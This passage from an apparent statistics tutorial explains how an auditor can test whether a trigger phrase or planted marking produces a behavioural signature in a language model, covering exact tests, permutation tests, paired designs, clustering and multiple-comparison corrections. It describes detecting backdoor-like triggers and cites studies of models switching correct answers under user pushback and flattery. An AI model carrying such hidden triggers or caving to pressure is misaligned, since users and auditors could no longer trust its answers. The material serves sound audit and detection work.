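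Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that its actual false-positive rate is below its nominal one. With 20 answers in each group, its false-positive rate, averaged over all the totals that might occur, is 0.8% if the feature's usual rate is 10%, and 2.7% if it is 30%. Both are below the 5% the auditor asked for, so the test misses more signatures than it would if its actual rate were 5%.

Lydersen (2019), in *Contingency tables*, ranks tests first by how close their actual false-positive rate is to the nominal rate, then by power. Fisher's test ranks poorly on these criteria when counts are small, but it remains popular. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, searched a clinical trial registry and found it in about 2,300 analyses, between 25% and 30% of those that compared two groups on a yes/no or categorical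 outcome.

Yates thinks the critics are wrong to blame fixed margins for the test's low false-positive rate. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the probability of eight or more heads is 0.055 and that of nine or more is 0.011. A test for too many heads at the 0.05 level therefore has a false-positive rate of only 1.1%, even though no margins are fixed. He advises reporting the actual p-value and paying less attention to the threshold. That works for an auditor describing one feature to careful readers, but it is less useful to someone who must decide whether to accuse a developer, or who monitors hundreds of models automatically, because they need a decision rule.

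In theory, the auditor could remove the gap by randomising her decision in borderline cases. With 11 cases in total, she would report a signature always at nine or more and 56% of the time at eight, which brings her false-positive rate for that total to exactly 0.05. Hardly anyone does this because the same data can then lead to different conclusions, as Fay and Hunsberger show. In their example, with 1 case out of 6 in one group and 7 out of 9 in the other, the randomised test rejects the null hypothesis 70.3% of the time, so two researchers with the same data would reach opposite conclusions 41.7% of the time.

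### The mid-p value

The mid-p value is half the probability of the observed division plus the full probability of the more lopsided divisions. For the emoji, it is 0.0138/2 + 0.0016 + 0.0001 = 0.0086. It is 0.047 for the closing question, 0.060 for the numbered list, 0.070 for the semicolon and exactly 0.50 for the summary phrase.

The usual objection is that the mid-p value guarantees nothing. As *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* notes, it brings the false-positive rate closer to the nominal level at the cost of occasionally exceeding it. Fay and Hunsberger exclude it from the methods they call valid for this reason, although they recommend it when a strict guarantee is not vital. (If the auditor had sent every request both with and without the phrase, she would need McNemar's test for matched pairs, where Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar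 test for binary matched-pairs data*, also favour a mid-p version over the exact one.)

With 20 answers in each group, the objection matters little if every answer has the same chance of containing the feature. The mid-p test's false-positive rate then stays below 5% whatever that chance is. It is 2.0% when the chance is 10%, 4.2% when it is 30% and 4.1% when it is 50%. If the trigger phrase raises the emoji rate from 10% to 40%, the mid-p test detects the change 71% of the time, compared with 62% for Fisher's test.

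### Barnard's test and Boschloo's test

Barnard's test and Boschloo's test gain power by dropping the restriction to tables with the observed total. Two groups of 20 answers can give 441 different results, since each count runs from 0 to 20. Both tests rank all 441 by how suspicious they are, then calculate the probability of a result at least as suspicious as the one observed. That probability depends on the unknown usual rate, so the tests calculate it for every possible rate and keep the largest value. Boschloo's test ranks results by Fisher's p-value. The common version of Barnard's test ranks them by the difference between the two groups' rates divided by its standard error.

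| Test | Emoji (9 and 2) | Closing question (8 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.0155 | 0.078 |
| Mid-p value | 0.0086 | 0.047 |
| Barnard's test | 0.0084 | 0.054 |
| Boschloo's test | 0.0084 | 0.043 |

All four tests give p-values well below 0.05 for the emoji, but for the closing question, two p-values are below 0.05 and two are above. Running all four tests and reporting only the smallest p-value would also raise the false positive rate, so the auditor has to name the test in her plan.

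Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's, so Boschloo's test has at least as much power. Barnard's approach does not guarantee this in general, and Baas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a badly chosen ranking gave less power than Fisher's test. They propose using an optimisation program to search for the set of results to flag that gives the highest average power over all possible pairs of rates, while keeping the false-positive rate at or below the limit everywhere. They report power gains of up to 35% over Fisher's test. The computation takes up to two hours for about 300 participants, and they recommend the mid-p value for samples too large for this method.

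Adding data can also raise the p-value, whatever the new observation shows. Fay and Hunsberger apply a two-sided test of Barnard's general kind to 5 successes out of 9 in one group and 7 out of 7 in the other, and get p = 0.0496. Adding one observation to the second group raises the p-value to 0.172 if it is a failure and to 0.0510 even if it is a success. Fisher's test can also lose power when a sample grows.

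### Whether to fix the margins

The oldest objection to Barnard's test is about whether the p-value should include the probability of getting that total number of successes. Barnard's 1945 example had two groups of three cases, with three successes in the first group and none in the second. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1/20, but Barnard argued that the probability of this result is at most 1/64, whatever the underlying success rate. Yates replied that 1/64 is the product of a 20/64 chance of getting three successes in total and a 1/20 chance that they all fall in the first group. By 1949, Barnard himself had decided that the 20/64 did not belong in the calculation.

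Yates supports his case with a bet. Suppose you draw two samples of five, in which each item has an even chance of being red, and bet that the first sample has at least three more reds than the second. The probability of winning is 0.055. It rises to 0.103 if you learn that there are five reds in total, and falls to 0.024 if you learn that there are four or six. A bettor who ignores the total will lose money to one who uses it. In the same way, he argues, the total number of emojis gives almost no evidence of whether the trigger phrase has an effect, but it indicates how easily chance could have produced the observed difference.

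Many statisticians remain unconvinced, because fixing the total also makes the set of possible p-values so coarse. But an auditor who assigned the phrase at random has a more practical reason to fix it. Barnard's and Boschloo's tests, which don't fix the total, assume that under the null hypothesis every answer has the same chance of containing an emoji. That is false here because some of her requests are much more likely than others to get an answer with an emoji.

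In an extreme case, 11 of her 40 requests ask for party invitations and always get an emoji, while the other 29 never do. The total number of replies with an emoji is then always 11. The phrase will be assigned by chance to eight or more of the party invitations 7.8% of the time, and both Boschloo's test and the mid-p value will then give a false positive at the 0.05 level. Fisher's test will give one 1.5% of the time. Its false-positive rate stays below 5% here because it relies only on the random assignment. Yates makes the same point about a trial of a vaccine that does nothing. The people who would have caught the disease will catch it anyway, and chance affects only which group they are in.

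Real requests will rarely be so extreme, so Boschloo's test will often be fine. If the auditor sends one fixed prompt many times with the phrase and many times without it, each answer in a group has the same chance of an emoji, and she can use Boschloo's test for its extra power. If she uses 40 different requests and the finding may lead to an accusation, Fisher's test is safer. The mid-p value is a reasonable compromise for screening features she plans to test again on new answers.

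### Counts and lengths

Fisher's test needs yes/no scores. For counts and lengths, an auditor can use a permutation test or a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which work with the numbers themselves.

A permutation test shuffles the trigger and control labels. The auditor calculates the difference in average length between trigger and control answers, then repeatedly divides the same 40 answers at random into two groups of 20 and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. For example, three trigger answers of 310, 290 and 260 words and three control answers of 240, 200 and 180 words can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. The real division gives the largest difference, so p = 1/20. Applying the same procedure to yes/no scores and going through every division gives Fisher's p-value.

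There are nearly 138 billion ways to divide 40 answers into two groups of 20, so a computer tries a random selection. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the formula p = (1 + count) / (1 + B), where B is the number of random divisions and count is how many produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With 9,999 divisions and a count of 120, p = 0.0121. Adding one to the top and bottom counts the real division too, so the p-value can never be zero.

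Rauba and colleagues apply the test to meaning. They collect answers to a prompt and to an altered version of it, and use another model to score how similar each pair of answers is. They then shuffle the answers and recompute the scores. Shuffling the scores directly would treat them as independent, even though each answer contributes to many scores. They warn that the test detects only differences that change the similarity score. Likewise, a test of average length can miss a phrase that makes some answers longer and others shorter.

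The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect a change of that kind. For every length, it compares the share of trigger answers at or below that length with the share of control answers, and takes the largest gap. With 20 answers in each group, the gap must be at least 9 answers, or 45 percentage points, for a two-sided p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.034, compared with 0.081 for a gap of 8). Because the test is sensitive to any kind of difference, it is usually weaker than a permutation test of the averages when the phrase just makes answers longer. The standard p-values also assume that no two measurements are equal, which is roughly true of word counts but not of em dash counts, since many answers contain none. These ties make the test conservative, which the auditor can avoid by running a permutation test on the largest gap.

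## Handling paired prompts and repeated samples

Fisher's exact test assumes that each answer got its trigger or control label at random, separately from the others. This held for the auditor's 40 requests, which she sent once each, but it does not hold for many audits. An auditor with few prompts may send each one ten times, so all ten answers get the same label. Or she may send every request both with and without the phrase, which pairs each trigger answer with a control answer.

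The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines the experimental unit as the smallest thing a researcher samples or manipulates independently. In an audit, this is often the prompt rather than the answer.

### Ten answers to one prompt

Suppose the auditor sends each of 20 trigger prompts and 20 control prompts ten times, getting 200 answers per group. Answers to a party invitation often contain emojis and answers to a tax question rarely do, so answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. The within-prompt correlation, r, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if all the answers to a prompt are the same in this respect. If 25% of all answers contain an emoji and r is 0.5, an answer has a 62.5% chance of containing one when another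 answer to the same prompt does, and a 12.5% chance when it does not.

Each answer is correlated with the m − 1 other answers to its prompt, and this increases the variance of the overall rate by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With ten answers per prompt and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 answers in a group are therefore worth about 200/5.5 = 36 independent ones.

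Pooling the answers makes the p-value too small. If 60 of the 200 trigger answers and 40 of the 200 control answers contain an emoji, Fisher's test gives a one-sided p of 0.014. But the true standard error is about 2.3 (√5.5) times what it would be if the answers were independent, and allowing for this raises p to about 0.16. If there were no signature, the pooled test at the 0.05 level would falsely detect one 20% to 25% of the time.

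In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models for recommendations, such as the best estate agent in Warsaw, and recorded whether each answer named a person. There were 2,400 answers, 20 for each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Correcting for this changed one conclusion. On nine questions asked in both English and a local language, the models named someone in 66 of 180 English answers and 28 of 180 local-language answers. Fisher's test on the pooled answers gave p = 0.0000073, but the corrected test gave p = 0.074, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

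Sampling more answers to the same prompts soon stops helping, because the answers to one prompt can never carry more information than 1/r independent answers, where r is the correlation between them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when language models judged the same item ten times, so the ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. An auditor gains equally little by having a judge score each answer repeatedly.

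If the number of answers is limited, the auditor should get each one from a new prompt. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) points out that one answer to each of many prompts estimates a rate more precisely than several answers to each of fewer prompts. Sending 200 prompts once each gives an effective sample size of 200 instead of 36.

Lowering the temperature to make the answers less random does not solve the problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true/false questions in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so every question scores 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

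Different prompts can also be too similar to count separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one measurement, this reduced 195 rows of data to 75 units. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times larger after allowing for the shared passages. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 9.

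### One summary per prompt

The auditor can estimate r from her own data by comparing how much the rate varies between prompts with how much it would vary if the answers were independent. But 20 prompts give only a rough estimate, and she cannot safely use one from elsewhere, since even within Żatuchin's study the design effect ranged from 2.31 for the Polish prompts to 8.86 for the Baltic ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting an effective sample size into an exact formula gives only an approximation. The effective sample size of 36 is useful for judging how much data she has, but she should not run Fisher's test as if she had 36 independent answers.

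She can avoid the correction by reducing each prompt to a single number, the share of its ten answers that contain an emoji. This gives 20 trigger shares and 20 control shares, which she can compare with a permutation test. She has to shuffle the labels among whole prompts, because shuffling them among the 400 individual answers would repeat the mistake of pooling.

The summaries also keep prompts with more sampled answers from counting more than others. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, intended to score one answer for each combination of prompt, model and instruction, but 87 combinations had five. When Keough kept only one answer per combination, the measured rise in flattery between two generations of Gemini models increased from 0.74 to 0.78 points on a five-point scale.

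An auditor who prefers Fisher's test could score each prompt by whether any of its ten answers contains an emoji, but she would then be measuring the rate per prompt instead of the rate per answer. A model that uses emojis in 10% of its answers, independently of the prompt, would score "yes" on 65% of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a developer's safety report that flagged four of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. Readers of the report could calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

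### McNemar's test for matched prompts

Suppose the auditor sends each of 20 requests twice, once with the phrase and once without. Emojis appear in nine trigger answers and two control answers, the same totals as in the original dataset. Fisher's test gave 0.0155 for those totals, but it doesn't account for which answers came from the same request.

McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant pairs, in which one version of the request got an emoji and the other did not. If the phrase has no effect, either version is equally likely to be the one with the emoji, like heads or tails in a coin toss. With n discordant pairs, of which b have the emoji in the trigger answer, the one-sided p-value is the probability of at least b heads in n tosses:

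p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

Totals of nine and two can arise in three ways.

| Emoji in both answers | Trigger answer only | Control answer only | Neither | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0.0327 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 0.0195 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 11 | 0.0078 |

The calculation is (9 + 1)/512 = 0.0195 for the 8 to 1 split and 1/128 = 0.0078 for the 7 to 0 split. The evidence is strongest in the last row because both requests that got an emoji without the phrase also got one with it. The auditor can't recover the split from the totals, so she has to record which answers form a pair.

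The number of discordant pairs limits how small the p-value can be. With four, the minimum is 1/16, or 0.0625, even if the auditor sent hundreds of requests. The exact test is also conservative. Fagerland and colleagues calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios at a nominal 5% level, and the rate never exceeded 3.7%. The highest rate for the mid-p version was 4.95%. For the 8 to 1 split, the mid-p value is 0.011.

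Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used McNemar's test to compare how models respond when a user disputes a correct answer with simple doubt ("Are you certain about that?") or with an emotional appeal. On 339 questions, Qwen2.5-14B switched to a wrong answer only after simple doubt in 33 cases and only after an emotional appeal in 10. The paired odds ratio is the ratio of these counts, 10/33 = 0.30 (p = 0.002 after correction for four comparisons). Yet the overall rates they report for the two kinds of pushback were nearly equal, at 19.5% and 18.8%. They conclude that the overall rates were misleading and that the paired test revealed the difference.

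Pairing alone cannot explain this contrast. Concordant pairs add equally to both totals, so discordant counts of 33 and 10 mean the totals differ by 23 questions, or 6.8 percentage points. The nearly equal rates must therefore be based on a different outcome or different questions. They may include cases in which the model withdrew its answer without giving another. Aamir and Bin Adil show elsewhere that counting such withdrawals changed the odds ratio for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.41 to 1.47. An auditor who finds a paired result that conflicts with the overall rates should check that both use the same scores.

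McNemar's test cannot detect a change in which as many answers switch one way as the other. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a study of 50 compressed models in which up to 21% of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased while the average score stayed the same. To detect such a change, an auditor could count how many answers differ between the original and compressed models and compare this with how many differ when the original model answers the same questions twice.

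### Several answers to each version

If the auditor collects several answers to each version of a request, she has both pairs and repeats. Suppose she sends each of five requests ten times with the phrase and ten times without it, and counts the answers that contain an emoji.

| Request | With the phrase (of 10) | Without (of 10) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party invitation | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Holiday plan | 6 | 3 | +3 |
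| Recipe | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Cover letter | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Tax question | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | +9 |

Fisher's test on the totals gives p = 0.038, but it ignores which request each output came from. A within-prompt permutation test shuffles the 20 labels separately for each request, so it never compares an invitation with a tax question. The total for the phrase reaches 19 or more in 1.8% of all possible shuffles, so p = 0.018. The p-value is smaller because differences between requests no longer add noise.

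The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test is a quick approximation to this. It makes a separate two-by-two table for each request and adds up the differences between the observed and expected counts:

z = Σ(a − E) / √ΣV

For each request, a is the number of trigger answers with an emoji, E is the number expected if the phrase has no effect, and V is the hypergeometric variance of a. Here z = (19 − 14.5)/√3.75 = 2.32, which gives p = 0.010, or 0.019 with the usual continuity correction of half an answer. When each version has only one answer, the test reduces to the approximate form of McNemar's test.

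Both methods test whether the phrase has any effect on these five requests. To test whether the phrase would raise the emoji rate on other requests of the same kind, an auditor needs one number per request, the difference in the last column. A sign-flip test calculates the probability of a total at least as large as the one observed if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Three of the 32 possible combinations of signs give a total of at least +9, so p = 3/32 = 0.094.

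These p-values can differ greatly. Suppose an audit covers 20 requests. For one of them, none of the ten answers without the phrase contain an emoji, and all ten answers with it do. The other 19 requests never get an emoji. The within-prompt test gives p = 1/184,756, because the phrase clearly affects that one request. The sign-flip test gives p = 0.5, because an effect on one request is almost no evidence of an effect on the others.

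The design effect is the wrong correction for comparing models that answer the same prompts. A prompt that brings out names in every model raises all their rates together, so it adds little to the difference between any two. In Żatuchin's study, Grok named a person in 38.0% of its 600 answers and Perplexity did in 34.0%. Ignoring the prompts gives a two-sided p of about 0.15, and applying the design effect of 5.90 would raise it to about 0.55. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, stratified by prompt, gives 0.071.

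### Prompts or trained models as the unit

The right unit of analysis depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If she claims only that the phrase affects a model's answers to one fixed prompt, each answer is a unit, provided she starts a new conversation each time. If she claims that the model shows the signature, the units are prompts, because she wants the result to hold for prompts she has not tried. If she claims that the training procedure produces the signature, the units are trained models.

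Testing whether marked documents change a model's behaviour requires training several models with the marking and several without, even if each model answers thousands of prompts. Suppose a researcher trains one model on marked documents and another on unmarked ones, and the first uses more emojis. The difference could be due to chance, because training runs can start from different random numbers or see their data in a different order. If the marking has no effect, the marked model still has a 1/2 chance of using more emojis, so the one-sided p-value is 1/2. With three models of each kind, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, which occurs when all three marked models use more emojis than any of the unmarked ones. With four of each, it is 1/70, or about 0.014. Using more prompts still helps the researcher measure each model more precisely.

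The models also have to be independent of one another. Aamir and Bin Adil tested three Llama models, but Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning the 8-billion-parameter model and training the pruned versions on outputs from that model and a larger one. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three models trained separately.

Standard formulas for clustered data can give too many false positives when there are few models. *GYROval* (2026) puts the false-positive rate at 8% to 12%, instead of the nominal 5%, for comparisons of 11 to 20 models. Permutation tests avoid this problem if the researcher assigned the training procedure at random, but they have little power with so few models. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends treating results from very few models as descriptions of only those models. Such results can still tell a user whether one provider's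 model has changed, but they can't support a claim that a planted fingerprint generally survives training.

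## Correcting the smallest p-value for the number of tests

The auditor with 20 trigger prompts and 20 control prompts tested five style features, and the emoji gave the smallest p-value, 0.0155. She cannot treat it as the result of a single test, because she would have reported whichever feature had the lowest p-value. The minimum-p test corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by m, the number of tests. It rejects the global null (the claim that none of the features differs between the groups) if the product is at or below the chosen level. Here the product is 5 × 0.0155, or about 0.077, which is above 0.05, so she does not report a signature.

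This multiplication is the Bonferroni correction. She could instead leave the p-value alone and compare it with 0.05/5 = 0.01, which always gives the same decision. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared 199 human turns in meetings with 199 model responses on five main measures, and it warns against both multiplying the p-value and lowering the threshold. Comparing the multiplied value, 0.077, with 0.01 would correct for the five tests twice.

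### Why the features need not be independent

Suppose the trigger phrase affects none of the five features. Each p-value then has a probability of at most 0.01 of being 0.01 or less. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. For m tests at a family-wise level of α, this gives

P(at least one p ≤ α/m) ≤ P(p₁ ≤ α/m) + … + P(pₘ ≤ α/m) ≤ m × α/m = α

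This argument holds however the features are related. If two false positives sometimes occur together, the sum of the false-positive rates counts the overlap twice and overstates the family-wise error rate, so the correction is stricter than necessary rather than too lenient. With five tests that each have a 1% false-positive rate, the family-wise error rate is 5% if the false positives never coincide, 4.9% if the tests are independent, and 1% if all five always coincide.

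The Bonferroni correction is valid whether or not the tests are independent, but it is often mistakenly thought to require independence. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026), which compares measurements on language models in emotional and neutral trials, states that Bonferroni "assumes independent tests" and is therefore too conservative for its correlated features. Bonferroni is probably too conservative there, but only because its bound has to hold for every kind of dependence, including the worst case.

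Šidák's correction does assume that the tests are independent. It replaces the smallest p-value, p, with 1 − (1 − p)^m, the probability that at least one of m independent tests gives a p-value that small. For the emoji this is 1 − 0.9845^5 = 0.075, still above 0.05.

Šidák's correction is usually conservative if features tend to appear together, like emojis and exclamation marks. It can give slightly too many false positives if features tend to exclude each other, as a closing question and a closing summary phrase might. Šidák's threshold for five tests is 0.0102, so even if the false positives never coincided, the family-wise error rate would be only 5 × 0.0102, or 5.1%. The gain over Bonferroni is also tiny, so an auditor loses very little by using Bonferroni, which needs no assumption about how the features are related.

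### Whether there is a signature, and which features carry it

The minimum-p test asks whether any of the features differs. If the answer is yes, the auditor can also name the feature with the smallest p-value, and any other feature with a p-value at or below α/m, because the union bound covers every test in the family. (Fisher's method, which merges all the p-values into one, can only tell her that there is a difference somewhere.)

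Holm's procedure lets her name more features without raising the family-wise error rate. She sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features she reports, counted as zero if she reports none. She finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × α/m, then reports the k features with the smallest p-values.

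Suppose she repeats the audit with many more prompts and gets the p-values below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni names one feature, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg four.

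Holm's looser thresholds still keep the probability of any false rejection at or below α. Suppose the phrase has no effect on three of the five features. Before its first false rejection, Holm's procedure can have rejected at most the two real differences, so its threshold is at most α/3. A false rejection can therefore happen only if at least one of the three unaffected features has a p-value of α/3 or less. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most α.

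Holm's procedure cannot detect a signature that the minimum-p test misses, because both begin by comparing the smallest p-value with the same threshold. On the original 40 answers, the smallest p-value is 0.0155, which is above the threshold of 0.01, so Holm's procedure stops there. Benjamini-Hochberg also detects nothing in these answers, because all five p-values exceed their thresholds.

The two error rates are the same when there is no signature at all, because every reported feature is then a false positive. They diverge when many features really differ. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) measured 80 linguistic features to explain why detectors of machine-written text do worse on text from models they were not trained on. For one kind of detector, 15 features correlated significantly with its accuracy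 after a Bonferroni correction and 37 after Benjamini-Hochberg. For another kind, the numbers were 28 and 58. When the detectors were tested on a new kind of text instead of a new model, no feature was significant after either correction.

A list of 58 features with a false discovery rate of 5% may well include two or three false ones, and an auditor cannot tell from the list which they are. That is acceptable for choosing candidates to test again on new answers. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) uses Benjamini-Hochberg in this exploratory way, ranking style features by the size of the difference and marking the significant ones. An auditor who intends to accuse a developer based on one feature should control the family-wise error rate instead.

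### Secret words that leak into stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and told them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. The word never appeared, but it often influenced the story. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

To measure the leak, they showed a guesser, usually the same model, two stories and asked which writer had been given a certain word. Random guessing would be right half the time. The guesser was right in 79.3% of trials for Llama 4 and 78.1% for Opus. When instructed more strongly to avoid anything associated with the word, six of the seven models avoided it so much that the guesser did worse than chance. For GPT-5.4, it was right in only 8.8% of trials. A result far below 50% also reveals a signature, so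 the tests had to be two-sided.

The study's appendix lists 21 tests on stories, three for each model. Eighteen have p-values of about 0.001 or less. The next smallest, about 0.04 before correction, is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the guesser was right in 169 of 379 trials (44.6%). The Bonferroni correction multiplies this p-value by 21, giving 0.84. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the threshold for the 19th smallest p-value is 19 × 0.05/21 = 0.045, so the result counts as a discovery. It passes because the 18 other results are strong, although they are not evidence about this comparison.

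Holtzman and West applied Benjamini-Hochberg across all their guessing tests and also report using Bonferroni. They write that every significant result in their main table survives Bonferroni, but Gemini's result cannot, since correcting for even two tests would raise its p-value to 0.08. GPT-5.4's 176 correct out of 420 (p = 0.0011) survives a correction for 21 tests, but not for more than about 46. Their experiments with jokes, essays and other models bring the total number of tests above that.

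The standard proof for Benjamini-Hochberg also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, at the price of dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With 21 tests the divisor is 3.65, so Gemini's threshold falls to 0.012 and its result drops out. (*A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) recovers some of the lost power for tests such as Fisher's, whose p-values can take only certain values.)

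The binomial test gives p-values that are too small, and correcting for multiple tests does not fix this. The test treats every trial as independent, but the same stories recur in many trials. A model's 420 trials come from the 105 possible pairs of 15 secret words, with each pair shown in both orders and with each word as the target. A rate of 79% probably still reflects a real leak, but a p-value of 0.04 calculated this way is very weak evidence.

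### Features too rare to detect

A correction can make it impossible for a rare feature to reach significance. Fisher's exact test gives its smallest p-value when every answer with the feature is in the trigger group. If f of the 40 answers contain the feature, that p-value is C(20, f)/C(40, f).

| Answers containing the feature (of 40) | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0530 |
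| 5 | 0.0236 |
| 6 | 0.0101 |
| 7 | 0.0042 |
| 8 | 0.0016 |

With five tests, the threshold is 0.01. A feature that appears in six answers cannot reach it, even if all six are trigger answers, but one that appears in seven can. Paired designs have a similar limit. *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing* describes an experiment in which 17 people each received two treatments in random order. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2^17, or about 0.000008, so if a researcher measured more than 6,553 outcomes, none could be significant with Bonferroni at the 0.05 level.

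A feature that can't reach the threshold can't cause a false positive, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for it. *CALDERA* explains, for a search through bacterial genomes, that such a feature's term in the union bound is exactly zero. Tarone used this fact in 1990 to loosen the Bonferroni threshold. As described in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017), his procedure finds the smallest whole number K for which at most K features can reach α/K, then uses α/K as the threshold. At most K features can produce a false positive, each with a probability of at most α/K, so the family-wise error rate is at most α.

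This changes nothing on the auditor's data, because her rarest feature, the semicolon, appears in eight answers. All five features can therefore reach 0.01, and K is 5. Suppose instead that she had replaced the semicolon and the summary phrase with two features that appeared in only five answers each. Only the other three features could then reach 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so K would be 3. (K could not be 2, because all five features could reach 0.05/2 = 0.025.) The emoji's p-value of 0.0155 would be below the threshold, and she would report a signature.

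She can drop rare features after collecting the answers because she looks only at each feature's total, which doesn't show how its cases divide between trigger and control answers. Dropping features because they divide evenly would invalidate the correction.

Tarone's method improves most on Bonferroni's when an auditor tests thousands of features. Suppose she tests 1,000 phrases, of which 30 appear in at least ten of the 40 answers and the rest in seven or fewer. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and Tarone's is 0.05/30 ≈ 0.0017. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* uses Tarone's method to reduce the number of patterns it has to correct for in a far larger search, where just seven nodes have around 10^14 possible patterns of connection.

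Tarone's procedure has an odd flaw, which is that it can reject a null hypothesis at a stricter level and accept it at a looser one. Zhu and Guo propose a sharper correction without this flaw. Bonferroni adds 0.0155 five times, once for each feature. Zhu and Guo add each feature's actual probability, under the null hypothesis, of a p-value of 0.0155 or less. For the semicolon this is only 0.0016, because its next possible p-value is 0.0218. The sum for the five features, in the order emoji, closing question, numbered list, semicolon and summary phrase, is

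0.0155 + 0.0155 + 0.0040 + 0.0016 + 0.0042 = 0.041

This correction is valid under any dependence between the features, and it would have let the auditor report a signature at the 0.05 level. But she had planned to use the plain correction, so her corrected p-value remains 0.077. Switching methods after seeing that number would raise her chance of a false positive. For a new audit with counts this small, she would do better to plan on the sharper correction.

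Another option is the Westfall-Young procedure, a permutation test that records the smallest of the five p-values after each shuffle of the labels. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is 0.0155 or less. Each answer keeps all its features when its label changes, so the shuffles preserve the correlations between features. She would need the scores for each answer, because the totals do not show which features occurred together. If she included every possible shuffle, the corrected p-value on her data would be at most 0.041.

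### What counts as a test

The number m should include every comparison that could have led the auditor to report a signature. She replaced three of her original features before collecting any answers, so those three do not count. If she had scored all eight features and dropped three after seeing the results, m would be 8 and her corrected p-value would be 0.12.

If she tries the five features on three sets of prompts, she runs 15 tests, and the emoji's corrected p-value becomes 0.23. Using one-sided tests in both directions doubles the count, and so does trying a second test, such as Boschloo's, on every feature.

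Each way of scoring a feature also counts as a separate test. An auditor might score whether an answer contains an emoji, whether it contains at least three, and how many it contains per 100 words. *CPMCGLM*, a software package for analysts who try several codings of one variable, offers the minimum-p rule, with the number of codings as m. The rule is conservative here because the codings are highly correlated. If the auditor searches for the best cut-off, each cut-off tried is also a test. *Enhancing statistical power in temporal biomarker discovery through representative shapelet mining*, which looks for informative stretches in time series, gives the plain Bonferroni divisor as the number of stretches times the number of cut-offs.

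An informal first screen can leave many tests out of the correction. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* corrects its p-values only for the features that had passed an earlier check, four in one case. If a check uses the same data and favours features that separate the two groups, the number of tests, m, should include every feature checked.

Researchers also have to decide which tests belong to the same family and should be corrected together. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) gave four models personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and compared their answers to exam questions in 18 subjects. Five of the 720 tests were significant. If the threshold was 0.05, well-calibrated tests would give about 36 significant results by chance, so five are no evidence of a difference. The study then corrected within the sex, ethnicity and migrant groups separately,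 and two results remained significant. Separate corrections allow a 5% chance of a false positive in each group, so the chance of at least one in the whole study could be as high as 15%.

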